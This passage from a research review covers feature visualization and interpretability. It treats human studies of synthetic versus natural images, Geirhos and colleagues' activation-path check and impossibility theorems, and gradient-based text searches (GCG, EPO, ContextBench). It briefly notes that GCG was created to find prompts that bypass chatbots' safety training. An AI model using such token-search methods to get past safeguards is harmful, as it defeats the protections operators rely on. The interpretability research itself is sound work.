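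The 2017 search needs different settings for different networks, so the researchers tuned it for each unit until the synthetic images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Photographs still helped people more than synthetic images did for every network where they tested both. They didn't test synthetic images for vision transformers, because the standard search produced incoherent images and they distrusted the one published alternative. With photographs, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images tended to help less with more accurate networks.

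The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes designed to fool a network. Its synthetic images were much more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still far more helpful. Robust training makes f less steep in directions in which photographs barely vary, so the search probably gains less by moving in those directions.

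Participants' confidence also did not reliably predict their accuracy with synthetic images. Those who felt sure were more often right on almost every network when they saw photographs, but on two networks at most when they saw synthetic images.

The most worrying result came when the researchers tested two networks with new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores with synthetic references fell nearly to chance, and scores with natural references dropped sharply. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so participants had apparently learned about only a very small part of the unit's behaviour.

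People learn even less from top images about what suppresses a feature. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants studied a feature's most activating images and then looked for its most inhibiting image among several others, but could not easily find it.

### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues used a version of the covered-photograph task to evaluate MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image at its average in natural images. They tested output units for 19 classes, such as peacock and broccoli, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. In a pilot, people with no references scored 83% because one of the squares often covered only background, so the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

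In the main experiment, MACO's images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images. The 2017 method's images made no significant difference. A better search evidently helps people, at least with units that stand for whole classes. But the experiment had no condition with natural reference images, so it can't show whether MACO's images would help as much as photographs.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images made by VITAL, which matches the activation statistics of reference photographs. Participants rated how well each image fitted a class name or, for inner neurons, the real image patches that activate the neuron most. VITAL scored much higher than MACO on both ratings. Participants also described class images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's images matched the hidden class names best.

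For inner neurons, however, the ratings measure resemblance to top dataset examples, which is close to what VITAL optimises. The ratings also can't show that synthetic images are better than natural ones, because natural images are the standard. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study modelled on the earlier experiments, and VITAL again did better than the other synthesis methods.

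Several recent projects did not compare synthetic images with photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses top dataset examples because earlier work found optimised images less effective for these networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants saw five top photographs for each of two SAE latents and predicted activations in parts of new photographs, with no synthetic condition. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their visualizations by eye because the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people.

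### What a correct prediction measures

Photographs from the two extremes make a lenient test. In the earlier example, f = x₁ + 3x₂, x₁ explains 79% of the variance on natural data, so "f detects x₂" is a misleading description. But since x₁ never exceeds 1, every natural input with f above 1 (about the top 6%) has a positive x₂. Likewise, every input with f below −1 has a negative x₂. Someone who believed the misleading description would therefore choose correctly for every pair drawn from these extremes, but only 70% of the time for pairs drawn from the 85th and 15th percentiles. People could score 82% on extreme pairs with a poor understanding of what a unit usually does, so the near-chance result at the 99th percentile is more informative.

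People can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the natural version of the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could tell from the weakly activating references what to rule out. Comparing scores with these baselines can change conclusions. The ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the 2023 study (83% against 80%), but the transformer is further above its own baseline.

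Elimination might favour natural references, since a weakly activating photograph is easier to match with other photographs than with synthetic images. But it can't account for the whole gap, because in the single-reference version of the 2020 experiment, participants saw no weakly activating references and still scored eight points higher with photographs.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features were SAE latents from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, participants scored 86 on features from a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 on features from DINOv2, a newer model of similar size trained without labels. Participants were nevertheless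 most confident when describing DINOv2's features. For each feature, they saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the percentage of correct choices to measure how interpretable a neuron is, whereas Borowski and colleagues used it to compare kinds of reference image. A low percentage may mean that the references are misleading, or that the unit responds to something that matches no human concept. Comparing both kinds of reference on the same units, as in the 2020 experiment, largely avoids this ambiguity.

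All of these tests use natural photographs, some of them partly covered, so they measure faithfulness on roughly ordinary data. If a synthetic image correctly showed that a unit responds most strongly to a texture found in no photograph, participants could not use that information and might even choose worse because of it. Borowski and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images had claimed these images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they are not limited to the natural distribution. The experimental results are evidence against that claim for natural inputs. Measuring how well people understand a unit's possible responses to any input would require a different experiment with unnatural test images.

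Geirhos and colleagues suggest a possible reason why photographs are more helpful. For the GoogLeNet units they examined, synthetic and natural images activated the same unit along very different paths through most of the network.

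## Testing whether a vision network processes synthetic images like photographs

The human experiments measured faithfulness by asking whether people could predict a unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues instead examined the network's internal processing. They argue that if an image is supposed to explain how a network processes photographs, the network should process that image in much the same way.

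They begin by defining an unreliable visualization method as one where someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula reverses this. Writing m(u) for the visualization that method m produces for unit u, it counts m as unreliable if there are two units u and v for which

m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

The sentence describes two different pictures for the same behaviour, while the formula describes units that behave differently but share a picture. In either case, a picture would not be enough to determine what a unit does. The standard is also very strict, because a single pair of units is enough for a method to fail it, even though the method could still be right about most units.

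Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can modify a network can change its visualizations almost at will while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs. Most developers have no reason to do this, so it is more useful in practice to know whether ordinary networks have a similar problem.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test used an unmodified Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) and the search method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Geirhos and colleagues visualized only output units because each corresponds to a known class. It is clear which photographs should activate the "cat" unit, but there is no such ground truth for a hidden neuron.

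A photograph of a cat activates many units in the layers before the output, perhaps including some that respond to paws or ears. A good visualization of the cat unit should activate many of the same units. To measure this, the researchers treated all the activations in a layer as one vector and compared the vectors from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations within each vector and then correlates the ranks.

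Suppose a layer has four activations. One image produces 5, 0, 3 and 1, and another produces 9, 1, 2 and 0. Counting from the lowest, the ranks are 4, 1, 3, 2 and 4, 2, 3, 1. With n activations, no ties, and d for the difference between each pair of ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Ranks are useful here because they don't depend on the overall strength of activation. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images nearly always activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten leaves the ranks unchanged, so greater overall strength alone would not lower the correlation.

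For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues calculated three averages. S_same compares photographs of the same class, such as two cats. S_diff compares photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. S_vis compares a visualization with photographs of its own class. They then put S_vis on a scale set by the other two:

score = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. With made-up values of 0.30 for S_same, 0.20 for S_diff and 0.22 for S_vis, the score would be 0.2.

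Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest contains 802,816 activations. The researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used ten random classes, ten visualizations of each and a sample of the possible pairs. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified and the few layers where S_same and S_diff differed by less than 0.01, and they smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

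### Different paths through two thirds of the network

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, activations from a visualization of a class resembled activations from photographs of that class about as much as activations from unrelated photographs did. Two other similarity measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result.

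Geirhos and colleagues would accept some difference in low-level features such as edges and colours, but they object that the difference continues into the middle of the network. If a visualization explains how the network processes photographs, it should produce activations similar to theirs wherever units respond to parts of objects or to more complex things. They also give little weight to similarity in the last third of the network, because different activations earlier could still lead to similar ones there. Similarity should rise somewhat near the output anyway, since the search maximizes an output unit and the layers just before it have to supply that activation.

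A score of 0 means that the activations are about as similar as those of photographs from different classes, not that their correlation is zero. A photograph of a pizza, for example, scores about 0 when compared with photographs of cats. The result therefore shows that the visualizations lack whatever photographs of their class have in common at those layers, but not that their activations are unlike those of any photograph. The score may also be imprecise in the early layers, where the class of a photograph probably has little effect, because dividing by a small gap between S_same and S_diff magnifies any error.

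An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations fail simply because they are off-distribution. They certainly are, since the researchers trained a small classifier that could distinguish them from photographs with 99.5% accuracy. To test the reviewer's idea, the researchers recalculated S_same and S_diff with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both, photographs of the same class were still far more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either distribution shift plays no role or the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

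The second possibility seems more likely, and the control does little to rule it out. The control compares NINCO photographs with other NINCO photographs, so both images share whatever makes that dataset unusual. The main test compares a visualization with ordinary photographs, so only one of the two images is unusual. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats that the network classifies correctly. This would show how low the score can fall when an image has the right content and only its style is unnatural.

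### Whether a different path makes the visualization wrong

A visualization can activate a unit through a different path than photographs do and still show correctly what the unit detects. Suppose a unit halfway through a network detects ears by taking the larger of two inputs, p and q. Input p responds to the soft edges of furry ears, and q responds to sharp outlines of ears. Photographs of cats activate p, while a visualization made of sharp outlines activates q. The network processes the two kinds of image differently until they reach the ear detector, but someone who concludes from the visualization that the unit detects ears is correct.

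Now suppose that the cat unit also receives input from a detector of fine grids, which almost never occur in photographs. A visualization full of grids also follows a different path, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the cat unit normally responds to grids. Early-layer scores could be equally low in both cases. The cases differ in whether the paths merge at a unit that detects something meaningful or stay apart almost to the output. The scores for Inception-V1 stay low through many layers and then rise, which fits a mixture of the two.

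The way the check compares activations may also lower the scores. The largest layer has 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, which makes exactly 802,816 values, so the vector lists every position separately. A cat on the left of the picture therefore produces a different vector from the same cat on the right. Photographs also vary in layout, but they usually show one main subject, while visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would remove this effect. The vector also includes activations that don't influence the cat unit, such as those caused by the background. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, as Görgün and colleagues do in VITAL, would reduce that problem.

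A visualization can pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. They therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. Top dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, but natural examples can also be badly misleading, as BERT's neuron 221 showed.

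The ear example suggests that passing the check isn't necessary either for learning only what a unit detects. Passing is necessary for the stronger claim that a visualization shows how the network processes photographs. The result is good evidence against that claim, but only for the output units of one network and one search method. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The check also did not cover hidden units, which most of the human experiments tested, so it is weak evidence about why people learned more from photographs.

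Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues advise running the check on any new visualization method and always looking at dataset examples as well. On a poster about the same work, they recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### Images that pass the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the check to a method that starts its search from a photograph instead of noise. The search changes the photograph to raise the activation of a feature f, but it pays a penalty for moving too far from the original photograph x₀:

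f(x) − λ ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

Here a(x) is the vector of activations in a fairly early layer. The method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images at every step. The tests used Inception-V1 again, with Pearson correlation. They covered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes and five values of λ from 0 to 10.

The accentuated images passed this test, but ordinary visualizations failed again. At moderate values of λ, the accentuated images correlated more strongly with other photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. The comparison excluded each image's own starting photograph, because including it would have made the result trivial. A strong penalty kept early-layer responses close to those for photographs but gave worse results in later layers. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary visualizations.

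A synthetic image can correlate more strongly with photographs of its class than they do with each other by being unusually typical of the class. S_same is therefore not really a ceiling on the score, and exceeding it does not mean that an image is more natural than a photograph, although "Feature Accentuation" describes the best of these images as "super-natural". For example, suppose the activations from each photograph of a class consist of a shared pattern plus independent variation of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while the shared pattern alone has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them.

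The method partly ensures that its images pass this test, since the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps the image's early-layer activations close to the original's. The later layers are a fairer test because the penalty does not act on them directly. However, a natural path through the layers does not guarantee a good explanation. When the researchers accentuated a photograph of an iguana toward "school bus", one of the classes the photograph activated least, the image changed substantially. An observer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original. "Feature Accentuation" adds a mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph already activates the feature.

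"Feature Accentuation" tested how much these images help people predict which photographs activate a hidden unit of Inception-V1. The task used photographs that strongly activate the unit but that the network represents differently from the unit's top dataset example. For each one, participants saw two more photographs that the network represents similarly to the first, and chose which of them also activated the unit. The 298 participants were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the top dataset example and 58.4% with an accentuated image. The paper reports the advantage as statistically significant, but it is small, and the task was designed for unusual cases in which a top example is likely to be unhelpful.

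Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison using only the last layer before the output. They plotted its activations for five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map. Images from the older Fourier search collapsed to one point far from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell near the middle of the photographs of the correct breed. This is encouraging, but VITAL works by matching activations, which gives it a built-in advantage on any test of this kind.

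### What a maximum can reveal

A better search might produce images that pass the check, but knowing a function's maximum would still tell us very little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise with theorems that assume a perfect search, which returns the inputs x_max and x_min that activate f most and least, along with their exact activations, f_max and f_min. Every input value and every activation lies between 0 and 1. A decoder D is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses those four pieces of information to predict the activation for every other input.

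One decoder ignores the images and always predicts the value halfway between f_min and f_max. Its error is never more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The first theorem shows that no decoder can promise anything better. For every decoder D and every function f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same four pieces of information, for which

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

where the maximum is over all inputs x. The theorem holds for functions in general, for neural networks, for networks trained to minimize their average error, for functions made of straight pieces, and for functions that only ever rise or only ever fall. A second theorem covers the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

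The proof uses pairs of very simple functions. The pair below is one of them, tilted slightly so that each function has only one highest and one lowest point.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.5, one is almost inactive and the other almost fully active, so any single prediction of the activation there is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. If x were the amount of fur in an image and natural images never went above 0.5, f₁ would be almost inactive on natural data, while f₂ would often be strongly active.

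The results for different kinds of function show how much someone has to know in advance. "No" means only that there is no guarantee.

| What is known about f | Can a decoder predict f(x) closely? | Can it tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
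| It changes by at most L per unit of change in the input | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

The lawn mower problem from earlier remains even when the search is perfect and the units are simple weighted sums. Let m be the amount of mower in an image and g the amount of grass, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.99m + 0.01g and another computes 0.01m + 0.99g. Both reach their maximum when m and g are both 1, so a perfect visualization of either unit shows mower and grass equally. But for an image with a mower and no grass (m = 1, g = 0), the first unit outputs 0.99 and the second outputs 0.01.

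A prior can help here. If the search subtracts (m² + g²)/2 from the activation, the best image for the first unit has m = 0.99 and g = 0.01, and for the second unit the amounts are reversed. Each image then shows what its unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a penalty could make weighted sums predictable, but this depends on the penalty chosen. A penalty that is lower when mowers and grass appear together would put the grass back into the first image.

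An observer who treats the network as a black box cannot rule out f′. A small L would rule it out, because it would stop f from changing sharply between one image and another. Adversarial perturbations show that ordinary vision networks lack such a limit. Networks trained to resist those perturbations should be closer to having one, which fits the finding that their synthetic images help people more.

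Two functions can share their top five or ten dataset examples and still behave very differently on other inputs, so Geirhos and colleagues expect the theorems' proofs to extend to dataset search. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

The theorems also describe the worst case, showing that a misleading f′ exists but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often this happens. In the earlier experiments, people predicted activations better than chance on average across many units. The theorems allow this, because an observer can be right about f and wrong about f′, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at. Still, the result suggests that trained networks are usually easier to predict than the worst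 case, at least for pairs of photographs with very different activations.

Geirhos and colleagues tested a prediction they drew from the theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, they started searches from the 20 photographs that activated the unit most strongly and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to be those that people had understood better in the earlier experiments (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and there was almost no correlation between how well people understood a unit and how far its searches strayed from a straight line (0.02). The researchers consider the result very preliminary.

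## Fluent text found by gradient search: EPO and ContextBench

The image searches all depended on changing pixels a little at a time, but text can't be changed gradually. A pixel can take any shade between green and red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense, as Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* (2020). Researchers tried to get around this by searching over mixtures of words. Later searches that swapped whole tokens worked better.

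### Searching over mixtures of words

A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word, and gradient ascent can adjust that vector freely. Poerner and colleagues tried this on their caption model and then replaced each optimised vector with the nearest real word. The optimised vectors were not close to any word's embedding. Their cosine similarity to the nearest one averaged 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction. No text can produce these vectors, and the substituted words activated the neurons less than the best text in the corpus did.

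They then searched over weighted mixtures of real words, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A mixture with all its weight on one word is simply that word, but the search may instead end at a blend of many words that activates the neuron strongly even if none of them does so alone. To push the mixture toward a single word, Poerner and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides them by a temperature and converts the results back into weights that add up to one. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.1 turns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.98 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature during the search gradually turns the mixture into a single word.

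On average, this version beat corpus search. It also found things that corpus search missed. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best sequence in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", while this version produced "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they". The neuron apparently responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing.

The technique did not transfer well to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, and the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one run, the most activating word for the position being changed was "hands". The search gave "hands" a very low weight early on and could not return to it as the temperature fell. That left the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, the most activating word was "for", but the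 words with the most similar embeddings barely activated the neuron, so they would have done little to guide the search toward "for".

### Swapping tokens with GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) always works with real tokens rather than mixtures of them. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find prompts that bypass chatbots' safety training, but the same search can maximize a feature's activation.

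GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and contains a 1 at the token's own index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. Looking up a row in a table has no gradient, but the multiplication does. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a number g(i, v) for every position i and every token v in the vocabulary. If position i currently holds token u, the estimated effect of replacing it with v is

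f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ≈ g(i, v) − g(i, u)

For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, a single pass yields 600,000 estimates.

These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist promising tokens. It creates a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a shortlisted one, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Suppose the estimates for three swaps are +3, +2 and +1.5, but the activation actually changes by −0.5, +0.2 and +1.8. GCG keeps the third prompt, although its estimate was the lowest. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process.

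The search relies heavily on exact scoring to identify which shortlisted tokens help. Cardoso and colleagues found that the tokens that actually raised the activation of SAE latents were spread almost evenly from the top of the shortlist to the bottom. The tokens with the best gradient estimates still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient is useful. They also report that GCG usually returns gibberish made of several languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

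### EPO adds fluency

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, is Thompson and colleagues' extension of GCG. It maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation for prompt t and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, averaged over its tokens. This is the earlier objective, f(x) + λ log p(x), with the log-probability divided by the length of the text.

A single λ would give a single compromise between activation and fluency. EPO instead uses eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps the best prompt for each. Every round goes as follows:

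1. For each of the eight prompts, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
2. Make 32 copies of each prompt and replace one token in each copy with a token from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their exact activation and cross-entropy.
4. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest score.

With one prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG. Thompson and colleagues ran 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics card. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO discards all but one of its prompts and rebuilds the population from that one.

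Suppose prompt A has an activation of 12 and a cross-entropy of 9, and prompt B has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 4. A scores 12 − 9λ and B scores 8 − 4λ, so A scores higher only when λ is below 0.8. Four of EPO's eight λ values are below 0.8, so if these were the only two candidates, EPO would keep four copies of each. If every activation were ten times as large, A would score higher at seven of the eight values.

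The surviving prompts approximate a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. The approximation can have gaps. For example, a prompt C with activation 9.5 and cross-entropy 7 belongs on the frontier, since A is less fluent and B is less active. But A scores higher than C for every λ below 1.25, and B scores higher than C for every λ above 0.5, so C never has the top score. A weighted sum can miss such compromises even if a researcher would find them the most informative.

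An example from Thompson and colleagues illustrates the frontier. They searched for 12-token prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog", and measured the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit among all other tokens. They rejected any prompt that contained "dog", because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. The table gives five of the prompts EPO found, with perplexity converted to cross-entropy.

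| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Lead of "dog" over the next token |
|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 4.3 | −1.6 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 9.8 | 4.6 |

Between the first and third prompts, cross-entropy rises by 1.0 and the lead of "dog" by 4.8. Between the third and the last, cross-entropy rises by another 4.5, but the lead by only 1.4. Stopping at the third prompt here keeps most of the gain in the lead and avoids most of the rise in cross-entropy.

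Optimizing a prompt for fluency also adds words that may not affect the feature's activation, just as an image prior can add grass under a mower. Thompson and colleagues check for this by trying 32 replacements for each token and recording how far the activation falls. If every replacement lowers the activation, the feature depends on that exact token. They found that a neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier context.

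### EPO and top dataset examples

Thompson and colleagues mainly compared EPO with dataset search on the neuron that responds to "i.e." and "for example". They ran EPO 60 times from random starting prompts and compared the results with the neuron's top 64 examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is typical of short passages from the Pile, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset examples. The highest activation at any cross-entropy was 10.2.

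EPO also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and the Spanish "ejemplo". Searching a large enough dataset could have found these, though not efficiently. It almost certainly would not have found "example f.ie.", which Thompson and colleagues think the model never saw in training. Like "i.e. for example", this phrase seems to activate the neuron by combining phrases that the neuron also responds to separately.

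The highest activation varied widely between individual runs, from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many things unrelated to examples, so someone who did only the worst run could have missed the neuron's main pattern. A stronger activation also doesn't help much if the feature has no simple meaning. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO again exceeded the best dataset example, whose activation was 4.6, but the prompts had no clear theme. They included words like "modules" and "subsystem", list numbers and the word "depending".

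A larger test was less favourable to EPO. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in activation space at each of seven layers, and tried to activate each direction with EPO and with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO produced stronger activations when prompts of any cross-entropy were allowed, but dataset search did slightly better when EPO prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. Twelve-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and the limit of 6 is about two standard deviations above that.

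This comparison slightly favours the dataset, because the limit did not apply to dataset examples. Random directions also have no particular meaning, so the test measures only how well each method finds high activations. The results still suggest that much of EPO's advantage comes from text that is less natural than the corpus. The "example" neuron shows that EPO can also beat the dataset at ordinary levels of fluency, at least with 60 attempts.

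### ContextBench

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on a wider range of features. They chose 205 SAE latents from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, varying how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or whole passages. They included latents for punctuation marks, topics, languages and refusals.

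They also built two variants of EPO. Replacing one token at a time can leave the search stuck when an improvement needs several changes at once. If an important word consists of two tokens, for example, changing either one alone may produce nonsense. Both variants occasionally change many tokens together:

- EPO-Assist shows the current prompts and their ranking to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for new, grammatical versions. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent. Its suggestions join the population, and the gradient search continues from there.
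- EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest.

For each method and latent, Graham and colleagues selected the text that most strongly activated the latent, among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They compared the EPO methods with plain GCG, the top dataset examples, and GPT-4o working alone. GPT-4o received the latent's top examples and an automatically written description of the latent, and wrote sentences meant to activate it. The last column shows the average activation ratio over all texts within this cross-entropy range. The ratio is a text's activation divided by that of the top dataset example.

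| Method | Beats GPT-4o | Beats top dataset examples | Average activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% | 3.79 |
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | – | 17.3% | 0.45 |
| Top dataset examples | 81.3% | – | 0.85 |

The win rates come from fewer latents than the benchmark contains. The appendix reports nearly the same percentages (95.9% instead of 95.1% in one place) but covers only the 102 latents from Gemma. GPT-4o produced texts in the permitted range for only 75 of those, so 97.3% corresponds to 73 wins out of 75. Many of its other texts were probably too predictable to qualify. Including them raises its average ratio to only 0.68, so the range restriction doesn't explain why it lost. A more important difference is that GPT-4o got no feedback on how strongly its sentences activated the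 latent, while EPO measured every candidate.

The activation ratios need more caution. The denominator is the top dataset example's activation, so no dataset example should have a ratio above 1, but Graham and colleagues report values as high as 35.38 for dataset examples. Some ratios are negative, although an SAE latent's final activation can't be. The researchers may have measured the two activations differently, for example with different amounts of surrounding text. This problem should affect the percentages less, because they compare methods on the same latent and don't depend on the denominator.

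The two variants improved on EPO only modestly. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat it on 57%, with an interval that includes 50%. Both seemed to help most with latents that respond to many different words.

The choice of target mattered more. The table uses each text's highest activation on any token. When Graham and colleagues instead optimised and compared the average activation over the whole text, EPO beat the top dataset examples on 67% of latents and EPO-Inpainting beat them on only half. GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents, after losing to it on 92% with the original target. The restriction on cross-entropy also matters. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without one and found GCG ahead of EPO on 63% of latents.

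### Celebrities, the digit "1" and a rash

Two latents show how this kind of search can improve a label. The top dataset examples for one suggested that it mostly responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. The latent may therefore represent fame more generally, and the corpus may contain more text about living celebrities. This result is especially useful because anyone can check it with ordinary sentences about historical figures.

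The automatic description of the other latent, which mostly responds to the digit "1", was wrong. GPT-4o relied on that description and did badly. The EPO methods don't use a description, and they found texts that activated the latent strongly.

Another of ContextBench's tasks shows how such a search can succeed in an unintended way. In this task, the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to make the model more likely to predict a chosen word at the end, rather than to activate a latent. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The target was "rash", and EPO rewrote the middle sentence as "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the search had raised the word's probability by using its medical meaning, which makes no sense in the story.

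The sentence is a poor answer to the task, but it correctly shows that medical words raise the probability of "rash" even in a story about politics. Similarly, if a feature responds to two senses of a word like "rash", a researcher interested in hasty decisions could get text about skin conditions. The researcher's only mistake would be to assume that the other sense didn't matter.

Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories for such shortcuts. EPO inserted the target word into the sentence in eight, used a second meaning in one, and reversed the story's implication with a conjunction in another. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in two and did neither of the other two things. Filtering out the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did for "dog", would remove the most common shortcut. Second meanings are harder to filter because nobody can list them all in advance.

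The ranking of the methods also reversed on the stories. GPT-4o, which knew the target word, did better than EPO on 87.5% of them. Anyone who reads the story can guess, without using gradients, which sentences would make a politician's plan seem rash. It is much harder to guess what activates a latent with a wrong label.

### What cross-entropy measures

All of these comparisons treat cross-entropy as a measure of fluency. Graham and colleagues tested this by asking five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. The sentences came from the story task and ranged from broken text to polished writing by GPT-4o. Cross-entropy evidently separates these well, but it may be much worse at ranking texts that are all fairly odd, which is what a search for strong activations tends to produce.

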